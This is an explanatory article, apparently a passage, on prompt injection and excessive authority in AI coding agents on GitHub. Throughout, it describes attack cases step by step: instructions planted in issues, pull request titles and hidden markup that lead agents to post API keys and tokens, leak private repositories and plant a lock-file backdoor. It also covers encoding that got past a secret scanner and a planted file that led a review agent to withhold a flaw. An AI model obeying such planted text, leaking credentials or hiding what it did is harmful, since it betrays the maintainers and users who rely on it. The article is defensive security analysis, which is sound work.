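# Prompt injection and excessive authority in AI coding agents

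## How a coding agent turns an issue into a pull request

An AI coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Software projects use these agents to sort bug reports, write fixes and review proposed changes, often without supervision. Open-source projects let anyone report a problem or offer a change, so much of what the agents read comes from strangers. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. What the outsider gains depends on the agent's authority, meaning the tools, permissions and credentials it holds while it runs. That authority is excessive when it goes beyond what the task needs. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need a key that can publish a release.

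Nakibly and Babo (2026) argue in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* that the code-hosting platform GitHub is probably where the largest number of privileged agents read the largest amount of untrusted text. Untrusted text is anything in an agent's input that someone outside the project could have written. An ordinary run on GitHub shows how this text reaches an agent and what the agent can access.

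### The parts of a GitHub project

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. An issue is a message attached to the repository, usually a bug report, a request or a question, with a discussion thread underneath. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, according to GitHub's glossary. Only the owner and invited collaborators can change the files directly.

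Everyone else works on a fork, a personal copy of the repository that they can change freely. They record their edits as commits on a branch, which is a parallel version of the files. When the work is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, a request to merge that branch into the project's code. A pull request from a fork is called a fork pull request, and the contributor writes its title, description and files. Once merged, the change becomes part of the project, and everyone who installs the next release receives it.

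GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, for a project. Each workflow is defined in a file in the repository and starts when a particular event occurs, such as a new issue, a new pull request or a set time of day. GitHub gives labelling new issues as a typical use. The machine that runs a workflow is called a runner. If GitHub supplies the runner, it is a fresh virtual machine each time.

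A workflow usually needs credentials. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a repository token, a key that lets the job act only on its own repository and expires when the job ends. Keys for anything else, such as a cloud account or a package registry, are secrets, which the maintainers store with GitHub in advance. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it, so an agent's workflow can read a publishing key only if someone added that key to the workflow.

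### One run from start to finish

In this invented but ordinary example, a small open-source library that parses dates has two maintainers and three agents. A triage agent sorts new issues, a coding agent writes fixes, and a review agent comments on pull requests. A stranger opens an issue reporting that the parser rejects 29 February 2000.

The new issue triggers an event that starts the triage workflow. GitHub provides a runner and a repository token, and the workflow adds a secret, the key used to make paid calls to the model. The runner hosts the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. The harness combines the maintainers' instructions ("choose a label for this issue") with the issue's title and body and sends the result to the model. The model returns the label "bug", and the harness uses the token to apply it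 to the issue.

The next morning, a maintainer reads the report, finds it plausible and mentions the coding agent in a comment. The comment triggers another workflow, this time with a copy of the whole repository on the runner. The harness assembles a longer prompt that contains general instructions from the agent's vendor, the project's standing guidance from an instruction file, the maintainer's comment, the issue thread and a list of tools the model may use.

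A language model only produces text, so the work proceeds as a loop:

1. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as a search of the files for leap-year code.
2. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, if they allow it, carries it out.
3. The harness appends the request and its result to the prompt and sends the whole back to the model.
4. The model writes the next call, or ends the loop with a final message.

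In the date library, the search finds a function that treats every century year as an ordinary year. The model issues tool calls to read the file, edit it and run the tests. One test fails because it contains the same mistake. The model corrects the test, reruns the suite and then has the harness commit the change, push a branch and open a pull request.

The third step of the loop matters most for security. Everything the agent reads, including source files, error messages and package documentation, stays in the prompt while the model decides on later actions, unless the harness trims it. A maintainer who has checked the issue has therefore checked only the first part of what the model will read. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages fetched during research and comments in third-party dependency code among the untrusted content that such agents read.

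The pull request now waits for review. To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start new workflows from most events that a workflow causes with its own repository token, so a maintainer starts the review agent by hand. On a pull request from a stranger's fork, the agent starts automatically. The agent reads the description and the changed lines and posts its comments, and then the maintainer merges the pull request.

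Commercial products follow much the same path. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes an agent that runs inside a repository's own workflows, either when someone mentions it in a comment or automatically on any GitHub event. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent opens its pull request earlier. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, once a maintainer assigns it an issue, the agent adds a reaction to the issue, creates a branch and opens a draft pull request before starting the session in which it pushes commits and updates the description. Each task is limited to one repository, one branch and one pull request, and each session to 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

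According to the same overview, a project can set Copilot to start whenever an issue opens. That removes the maintainer who, in the date library example, read the stranger's report before the coding agent did. Isbarov and colleagues study fully automated setups like this, in which an outside contribution starts the agent and nobody approves the run first. Requiring approval stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run. Otherwise, the agent reads the same text with the same authority as it would have without the approval step. The date library's maintainer would have approved the run, because the issue looked like a sensible bug report about leap years.

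### Four roles

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub into four roles. The date library has three of these roles but no separate agent for continuous integration (CI), the practice of building and testing every change automatically.

| Role | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | New issues | Label, classify and prioritise issues, and find duplicates |
| Review agent | Pull requests: the description and the changed code | Comment, and in some projects approve or request changes |
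| CI agent | Whatever its workflow supplies, such as the output of failed tests | Run shell commands, often with tokens and secrets within reach |
| Coding agent | Issues, pull requests and repository files | Edit code, run commands, propose changes |

An agent can have more power than its role requires. All three of the library's agents run inside workflows, so each has whatever access its workflow file grants. A triage agent with a shell and a publishing key in its environment can do what a CI agent can do, even if it is instructed only to apply labels. Nakibly and Babo note that agents in all four roles commonly hold a GitHub token, and many of them start on events that any account can trigger.

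The risk also depends on who writes a text and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file on its front page, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a programmer asks an assistant to add the project's library to an application. A malicious README therefore harms visitors, and only a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users would write one. By contrast, anyone can write issues and pull requests, and the agents that read them belong to the maintainers and carry the maintainers' credentials.

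Many projects have adopted these agents. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues searched the code on GitHub and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts may overstate the number of projects, because one project can have several such files, and Anthropic's setup program offers a choice of workflow files to install. The search also left out other products and any agent that a maintainer assigns to an issue without such a file. It did not establish how many of the workflows are exposed, which depends on whether strangers can start the agent and what access the agent has when they do.

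### One stream of tokens

The harness combines the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model then computes a likely continuation, token by token. Harnesses label passages as coming from the developer or from a tool, and vendors train their models to give the developer's passages more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. No separate mechanism executes the instructions and treats the rest only as data.

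Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the difficulty arises because models follow instructions in the text they receive, which makes them useful, but cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website builds a SQL command by pasting in a visitor's name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and add another. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the name separately. The database engine then never interprets the name as a command, whatever it contains.

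Willison holds that prompt injection and SQL injection share an underlying problem, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the comparison misleads people about how to fix prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so a defence can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions, marking passages as data and scanning for attacks all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

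The two positions are compatible, since Willison's comparison is about the cause and David C's objection is about the fix. Neither implies that every attack works. Isbarov and colleagues report that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in pull request descriptions, and Nakibly and Babo found planted attacks in only about one in 3.3 million of the issues, pull requests and comments they examined. But how often an attack succeeds can change with its wording, the model and where the text appears, whereas a parameterised query works whatever the input.

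David C expects trouble from people who miss the difference between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without their builders dealing with the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to applications at a similar pace.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the outsider addresses the agent, for example in a comment on the date library that mentions the coding agent and asks it for something the maintainers would refuse. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the agent reads for its task, and the attacker needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will read it. The distinction is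 sometimes unclear on GitHub, because an issue can both start the triage agent and be the document it has to read. Willison separates both kinds from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its vendor's rules. He says that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss prompt injection as the vendor's embarrassment, when their own credentials are at risk.

### The confused deputy

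Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics on its own use, and the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save them. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

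According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the operators give it one for the statistics file. A user who cannot write to the billing records has no capability for them to give the compiler.

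The date library's triage agent is in the same position as the compiler because it acts on a stranger's text with the maintainers' token. The stranger is allowed to post text, while the maintainers can label issues and the repository token may allow much more.

Hardy's remedy only partly applies to agents, however. In the compiler, separate pieces of code write the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right permission. In an agent, one model handles both the maintainers' wishes and the stranger's, and no line of code marks where a tool call stops serving the maintainers. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that the confusion will happen and to estimate the damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

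By that measure, the date library loses little if its triage agent can only apply labels, since the harm is limited to some mislabeled issues. If the same agent has a shell and the publishing key, the harm could extend to everyone who installs the library. The stranger's text might be identical in both cases. Hardy similarly noted that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

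### The lethal trifecta, and an attack outside it

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. His example is a GitHub connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools to a language model. The connector could read public issues and the user's private repositories, and it could open pull requests that anyone could see. An attacker could therefore file an issue with instructions that led the agent to publish private data in a pull request.

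A public library's code is open to all, but the coding agent's runner still holds private credentials: the repository token, the key for the model and any other secret in the workflow. The agent also has many ways to leak them, because its job requires it to publish something, and a comment, a commit or a pull request can contain a copied key. Isbarov and colleagues therefore find that a normal automated workflow has all the elements of the trifecta.

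They go further and call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks, but one of their own experiments shows that this claim is too strong. In that experiment, a pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret values, along with an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed such comparisons and that the reviewer should leave them alone. The harness loaded this file as guidance from the maintainers, even though it was part of the change under review. Claude, acting as the reviewer, did not report the flaw, though it did in a run without the file. Two of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the instruction-file attacks. Removing such files before the agent starts prevents this attack, but a pull request's description can still mislead some models in the same way.

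This attack needed neither private data nor an outside channel. The attacker wanted a favourable review, and the agent posted one where it posts all its reviews. Vendors have usually responded to the data thefts on Willison's list by blocking the channel through which the data left. Even if the date library's maintainers removed their review agent's access to every secret and to the network, it could still recommend merging a stranger's flawed code.

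## Where the agent's authority comes from

A misled agent can do only as much damage as its authority allows. That authority comes from GitHub's defaults, the workflow file, the harness, the machine and sometimes the login of whoever started the agent. Many of these permissions date from when workflows ran only scripts that followed the same steps every time. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), agents have to take in untrusted text and decide what to do while they run.

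### The repository token

GitHub gives every job a repository token, whether or not the job needs one. The token's permissions are divided into scopes, each covering a part of the repository, such as `contents` (files, branches and releases), `issues` and `pull-requests`. A workflow can set each scope to read, write or none (GitHub, 2021).

If the workflow file specifies no permissions, the token gets one of two default sets. According to *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a page of GitHub's documentation, the permissive set grants write access to almost every scope, including code, packages and deployments. The restricted set grants only read access to the repository's contents, packages and basic metadata.

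In February 2023 GitHub judged write access by default "too permissive" and made the restricted set the default for new personal repositories and new independent organisations. Existing projects kept their old setting, and a new repository inside an organisation inherits the organisation's. A repository created today can still start with a write token if its organisation predates the change and nobody has updated the setting. If the date library was created in 2019 and its maintainers never changed the setting, its triage agent has a token that can push code.

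The maintainers could fix this in the workflow file, since the scopes set there for a workflow or a single job override the default. But GitHub has no scope for labels alone, so an agent that applies labels would still need write access to `issues`, which also lets it edit, close and comment on issues.

The token expires when its job ends, so a thief has to use a stolen copy while the job is still running. GitHub limits the token's life to six hours on its own runners and 24 hours on runners that the maintainers host.

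### Secrets and leftover credentials

Secrets can last much longer. A publishing key, for example, may stay valid until someone revokes it. The service that issued a secret determines what it permits. A workflow gets only the secrets that its file includes, but an agent usually needs at least one, the key for the model.

Maintainers can normally find out which secrets an agent holds by reading its workflow file. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product in which maintainers describe a job in plain language for an agent to carry out, has an exception. According to GitHub's *Token Reference*, if the repository contains a secret with a certain reserved name, the product automatically passes it to the agent's GitHub tools, even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. A broad token stored under that name months ago therefore gives every such agent in the repository broader access, and a reviewer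 who reads only the workflow file won't notice.

Another credential can end up on the runner's disk without anyone choosing to put it there. A workflow that needs the project's code usually starts with `actions/checkout`, GitHub's component for copying a repository onto the runner. By default, this step saves the repository token so that later steps can push changes without logging in again. Isbarov and colleagues found the token in the copy's Git configuration file, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of their attacks used the token and succeeded, after the sandbox and network restrictions had stopped three simpler attempts.

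Since version 6, the checkout step has kept the token in a separate temporary file. Git needs to read that file, so other programs running under the same account generally can too. Maintainers can stop each checkout step from saving the token, and *Set persist-credentials*, a pull request on GitHub, does this throughout one project's workflows.

### A shell, the network and the developer's login

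The harness's vendor and the workflow's author together decide whether an agent gets a shell, and the defaults differ between products. The date library's coding agent needs one to run the tests. With a shell, the agent can do whatever the account running the shell can do, including reading files and environment variables and starting other programs. In practice, this means the agent can use any credential that its process can read, including one the maintainers meant for a different purpose. Some harnesses run the shell in a sandbox that hides environment variables, and Isbarov and colleagues found that such details could decide whether an attack worked.

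Network access comes from whoever operates the runner. By default, a GitHub-hosted runner can connect to any address on the internet, because builds routinely download packages. The same connection lets an agent fetch pages containing more untrusted text and send data out. Some products restrict this access; for example, GitHub puts the agents in Agentic Workflows behind a firewall.

An agent on a programmer's laptop gets its authority from the programmer's account, including access to its files, environment variables and logged-in programs. In the usual setup, which Haulos describes in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, the developer puts a personal GitHub token in the environment and tells the agent that GitHub's command-line program is available. GitHub then treats the agent's requests as the developer's. Someone who maintains several projects may give an agent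 write access to all of them to find out why a test failed in one. Haulos mentions precautions such as a short-lived token with fewer permissions and a local sandbox, but a developer has to add them deliberately.

### Connectors that reach other repositories

Connectors give an agent access beyond the repository it works in. A developer who runs GitHub's MCP connector locally creates a personal access token for it, and GitHub advises them to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". The token can cover a few chosen repositories or all of them.

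Agentic Workflows include the connector by default. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, this lets the agent read the current repository and every public one. To read other private repositories, the agent needs an additional token or a GitHub App, which is a separate identity with its own permissions. A further setting limits which repositories the agent may read through the connector. If an organisation adds a token so that an agent can read one private repository but leaves this setting out, the agent can read every repository the token covers.

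### Events that an outsider can cause

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository, comment on one, or open or update a pull request from a fork, and each of these events can start a workflow. Assigning or labelling an issue can also start one. This requires a role in the project, but many projects automate it for each new issue. Starting a workflow by hand requires write access.

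Restricting who can start an agent doesn't restrict whose text it reads. If the date library ran its triage agent every Monday over the week's new issues, strangers couldn't trigger it, but it would still read all the issues they filed.

Two main pull request events can trigger a workflow, and they differ in what the workflow receives. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed change into the project. If the pull request comes from a fork, the contributor controls that commit and can rewrite the workflow file, so GitHub treats the whole run as untrusted. It makes the token read-only, withholds other secrets and can hold the run until a maintainer approves it.

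With a read-only token, a workflow can't do some jobs, such as labeling the pull request. For these, GitHub offers `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own workflow file with the project's privileges.

| | `pull_request` from a public fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The merge commit, which the contributor controls | The project's default branch |
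| Repository token | Read-only | Whatever the project grants, including write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available if the workflow includes them |

Using a review agent gives a project a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, because the agent needs access to secrets to get its key for the model. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's Gemini workflow to this event so that it could use the repository's secrets on fork pull requests. The date library also uses this event, so its review agent can start automatically on a stranger's pull request.

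### Why the rule about strangers' code is not enough

The well-known danger of `pull_request_target` is that a workflow can fetch and run a contributor's code, for instance to test it, while holding the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub (2026) blames it for multiple supply-chain incidents. GitHub warns against fetching, building or running an outsider's code in such a workflow while it holds secrets or a privileged token.

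GitHub has begun to enforce parts of this rule. Since 8 December 2025 it has taken the workflow file from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before then, a pull request aimed at an old branch could run an outdated and vulnerable version of the file. In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of the checkout step, which blocks the common dangerous ways of fetching a fork's code, and scheduled the same change for older supported versions on 16 July. Workflows that pin an exact version don't get the change until someone updates them. GitHub also plans a default policy that will block `pull_request_target` unless a project explicitly allows it.

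All of this assumes that a stranger gains control by getting code to run, which is nearly true for a conventional script. A script that labels pull requests by which files they change will do the same thing whatever their descriptions contain. Text can hijack it only if the workflow pastes that text into a command, which is a known bug that has an established fix.

With an agent, the description can influence which tools the model calls. Suppose the date library's review agent follows GitHub's rule exactly. It never fetches the fork and receives the description and changed lines only as text. Every program on the runner comes from the maintainers, the agent's vendor or GitHub. A misleading description can still lead the model to use the write token. The new checkout step can't prevent this because the workflow never uses it to fetch anything.

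The rule protects the triage agent even less. Opening an issue brings no code into the project, so GitHub does not apply the fork restrictions, and the workflow runs with its ordinary token and any secrets its file includes. That was a sensible design when scripts only stored or sorted the text of an issue.

### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls the underlying weakness "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Excessive agency lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions. OWASP traces it to three causes:

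- Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it doesn't need. OWASP's example is an agent that should only read documents but uses an extension that can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions mean that a tool's credentials allow too much in the systems behind it, as when a tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take high-impact actions without anyone checking them first.

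An agent has excessive authority when it has tools or permissions that its task doesn't require. Its autonomy determines whether someone has a chance to stop it before it uses that authority. The date library's triage agent applies labels without supervision, which is reasonable because a maintainer can quickly undo a wrong label. Letting an agent publish a release without supervision would be dangerous.

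The table compares what each of the library's agents needs with what it has. The maintainers kept the old permissive token setting and gave all three agents a shell. They also created the coding agent's workflow by copying their release workflow, including the publishing key.

| Agent | Needed | Granted | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Read the issue, write to `issues`, use the model | Write access to almost every scope, the model key, a shell, open network access | Write access to code, packages and deployments; the shell; network access beyond the model |
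| Coding agent | Read and change code, open pull requests, run tests, download packages, use the model | As for the triage agent, plus the publishing key and a token saved on disk | The publishing key; write access to packages and deployments; network access beyond the model, GitHub and package sources |
| Review agent | Read the change, post comments, use the model | As for the triage agent, through `pull_request_target` | Write access to code, packages and deployments; the shell; network access beyond the model |

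The publishing key is the worst item in the table, and nobody decided that the coding agent should have it. The maintainers can delete it from the workflow and narrow the token's scopes without making any of the agents less useful. The coding agent could still push a branch containing bad code, because it needs to push branches to do its work.

### A personal token across private repositories

An agent can have more authority than it needs outside the repository where it works. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated the consequences with a connector on a developer's machine. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a demonstration GitHub account with a public game repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. A user then asked the agent to look through that repository's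 open issues.

The model, Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It collected material from the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public game's repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. The researchers argue that many people choose "always allow" and stop watching. The demonstration shows that the token set the limit on the damage. If the token had covered only the game, the model could have followed the instructions in the same issue and found nothing private to publish. The demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds.

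A narrower token also prevents legitimate work across repositories. Invariant Labs therefore proposes letting an agent use several repositories, but only one per session. The company sells a product that enforces such rules, though a developer could get much of the benefit by creating a separate token for each project.

The researchers say that the connector has no flaw in its code and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem by changing the code. The token allowed every call the agent made. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora found no response from GitHub. A report filed in August 2025 reproduced the attack and went stale without an official reply.

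### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security published a similar attack on Agentic Workflows, where nobody is present to confirm the agent's actions. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive and included a request for a file from a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the file and posted the contents in a public comment.

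MCP Directory's *GitLost* found that the published workflow's declared permissions were read-only and covered only its own repository. The only write action it allowed was one comment. The agent's access to the private repository came from a personal token that the researchers had added separately. A gateway kept the token from the agent, which could use it only through the connector. This protects the token from theft, but it didn't protect the file the attacker wanted, because the agent was allowed to read it.

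Levi reports that GitHub's other safeguards stopped the comment at first, but the researchers then found that adding one word led the model to comply.

Some of the claims about GitLost go further than the test. Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, but in this setup an outsider couldn't have assigned the issue, so automation or a maintainer had to do it. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. The researchers used their own repositories, and the leaked file was a short README. GitHub also documents a Lockdown Mode for public repositories, which keeps agents using custom tokens from seeing issues by people without push access. If the account that posted the test issue had push access, such a filter would have let the issue through, but it might have blocked one from a stranger.

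The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, or added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. Forkast later wrote that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had issued no security advisory or public statement. If so, the update missed at least one relevant page. In September 2026, *Cross-Repository Operations* still explained how to give an agent access to private repositories without warning against doing so for an agent that answers public issues.

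Several developers objected that GitLost isn't a vulnerability in GitHub. The researchers had created a broad token and given it to an agent that strangers could address, and GitHub's documentation already advised users to limit a token to the necessary repositories. MCP Directory accepts these facts but replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests. It thinks the important question is how many organisations have a similar setup, but it can only guess that some do.

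The objection is right about the cause, but that makes the problem harder to fix with a software update. GitHub can't tell from a token alone whether its owner meant to give a public-facing agent so much access. One commenter quoted by MCP Directory proposed that an agent should never have permissions that the person addressing it lacks. The date library's triage agent can't follow this rule completely, because it has to apply labels and strangers can't. The rule is much easier to follow for read access, since an agent that replies to public issues rarely needs to read anything the public can't. Under that limit, the agent in Noma's test would have had only public files to post.

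## Instructions planted in issues, comments and pull request text

Workflows often paste the text of an issue or pull request into the agent's prompt. The security researcher Aonan Guan reported that Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests, copied the pull request's title straight into its prompt (post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli*, 2026). Google's Gemini CLI Action did the same with an issue's title, body and comments.

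An agent can also fetch the text with a tool call, such as when a user or workflow asks it to go through the open issues. Invariant Labs' planted issue reached Claude this way. A workflow that cleans an issue's body before building the prompt doesn't protect against a comment the agent fetches later.

A maintainer passes an issue's text to GitHub's Copilot agent by assigning it the issue. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published in August 2025 by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes asking the agent to write out the prompt it then receives. The reply contained general instructions followed by the issue's title and description, each between labelled tags. A model's account of its prompt can be wrong, but a test in the related Copilot Chat supported this one. Trail of Bits put a made-up conversation inside an invented tag in an issue. The model had no way to tell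 GitHub's tags from tags a stranger had typed, and it followed the instructions in that conversation.

### Text that the web page hides

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a plain-text format that also accepts some HTML. When GitHub displays an issue, it leaves out anything without a visible form, such as HTML comments. The maintainer reads the displayed page, but the agent usually gets the Markdown source, which includes the hidden text. A stranger can therefore write an issue that contains one request for the maintainer and another that only the agent receives.

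Trail of Bits reported that instructions couldn't be hidden in HTML comments because GitHub stripped these before passing an issue to Copilot. Some other markup left a blank space on the page, so the researchers settled on image markup, which displayed nothing and which GitHub only partly removed. Yet Guan's attack on Copilot, published eight months later, used an HTML comment. Neither post explains the difference. GitHub may have changed its filter, or the comment may have reached the agent by another route, such as a tool that fetches the raw issue. Maintainers can't rely on the filter in either case.

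In the date library, a maintainer read the leap-year report before mentioning the coding agent, but saw only what the page displayed. The editing view shows the full source, but a maintainer has little reason to open it for a sensible bug report. In Guan's test, the hidden text didn't appear in Copilot's pull request either, so a reviewer who looked only there would have missed it.

Attackers need to hide instructions only if a person will read the issue before the agent does. When a workflow runs automatically on each new issue or pull request, the instructions can appear openly in the title, as they did in two of Guan's three attacks.

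### Keys that leave in comments and commits

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a weakness in GitHub and GitLab workflows that put text from issues, pull requests or commits into an AI agent's prompt. The agent could often run shell commands or modify the repository. According to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*, an instruction planted in that text could make the agent leak secrets or alter a workflow. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub AI Inference among the agents involved.

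Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this weakness, which doesn't mean they were broken into. Google's Gemini CLI repository was also vulnerable, and Google patched it within four days. Other affected projects need to fix their own workflow files. Aikido published search rules that find the pattern, and it advises projects to limit the agent's tools, check its input and avoid running its output directly.

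Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three vendors' agents in April 2026. He called the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to control machines they have broken into. This method needs no such server because the attacker's instructions and the stolen keys both pass through GitHub.

In an attack on Claude Code Security Review, the instructions were in a pull request's title. The tool started Claude without restricting which commands or other tools it could use, and the process inherited every environment variable in the job. Claude ran commands that listed those variables. It then included the model key and the repository token in its report as a security finding, and the workflow posted the report as a comment. Both credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, where an attacker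 could read them without leaving anything in the pull request's discussion.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used and added warnings to the documentation. Guan points out that another command can retrieve the same data. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use, because a list of forbidden tools will always miss some.

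GitHub's usual restrictions on fork pull requests block this attack, but the date library's review agent runs on `pull_request_target`, which lifts them.

Issues have no such protection. To attack Google's Gemini CLI Action, Guan opened an issue and added comments with more insistent instructions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* mentions that these included a fake section of instructions. The agent had the model's API key in its environment and permission to comment, and it posted the key publicly. Google accepted the report, though Guan's post doesn't describe a fix.

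Copilot had better defences. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment in which the agent ran shell commands, scanned each commit for secrets before pushing it, and used a firewall that allowed only approved addresses. In Guan's test, an instruction hidden in an issue led Copilot to save information about the runner's processes to a file and commit it. All three defences failed:

- The filter covered only the shell. The harness and the GitHub connector ran as separate processes on the same machine with their credentials intact, and the shell could read their environments.
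- The scanner looked for the characters with which GitHub's tokens begin. Copilot had encoded the file, so those characters no longer appeared.
- The firewall had to allow GitHub, because the agent pushes its work there.

The resulting pull request contained four credentials, including the repository token and a personal access token. GitHub first closed the report, saying that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's code to show that the filter existed to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then described the exposure as a known consequence of the design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

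Techzine reports that in March 2026 GitHub published plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections from workflows. A firewall wouldn't have stopped Guan's attack, because it sent the keys out in a commit to GitHub. Running the agent's shell where it couldn't inspect other processes would have prevented the theft earlier.

RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, took a repository token from a developer's workspace in GitHub Codespaces, which provides ready-made development environments in the cloud. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot received the issue's description as a prompt, including text hidden in an HTML comment. The hidden text led Copilot to load a pull request the attacker had prepared, which contained a link to a file outside the project that held the token. Copilot read the token through that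 link and wrote it into a web address in a new file. The code editor automatically tried to download from that address, which sent the token to the attacker. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw after Orca reported it.

### A backdoor in the proposed code

An attacker who can't steal a key may still get malicious code into a project. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the researchers built a small web application and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French translations. The visible text was a polite, reasonable request. The hidden text was an invented conversation in which a user gave Copilot extra requirements and Copilot had already agreed to them. The researchers say this makes Copilot less likely to refuse later.

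Following the extra requirements, Copilot downloaded and ran a script while installing a translation package. Copilot's firewall allowed the download because the script was on GitHub's file-hosting domain, where anyone can publish. The script then changed the project's lock file, which records the exact version and download address of each package the project uses. The new address for one legitimate package led to a copy with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on any server hosting the application.

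Copilot opened a pull request that added the translations and didn't mention the script. The researchers chose the translation request because it gives the agent a legitimate reason to change the lock file. They say programmers rarely review such files and check each address in them even less often.

The attack used only authority that a coding agent needs, which is to run commands, download packages and propose a change. Taking away every secret would not have stopped it, because the backdoor left the runner inside the pull request the maintainer had asked for. A stricter firewall would have blocked this script, and checking the lock file against the official package registry would have revealed the altered address. Neither measure would catch a subtle flaw that the model writes directly into the code.

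The attack succeeds only if a maintainer merges the change. The researchers owned the repository, so the demonstration doesn't show how many maintainers would have noticed the backdoor. They also don't report how many attempts the attack took. The demonstration does show that Copilot could complete the requested feature and plant the backdoor in the same run, which left the reviewer with a working pull request and no obvious reason to suspect it.

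### Flaws in the harness

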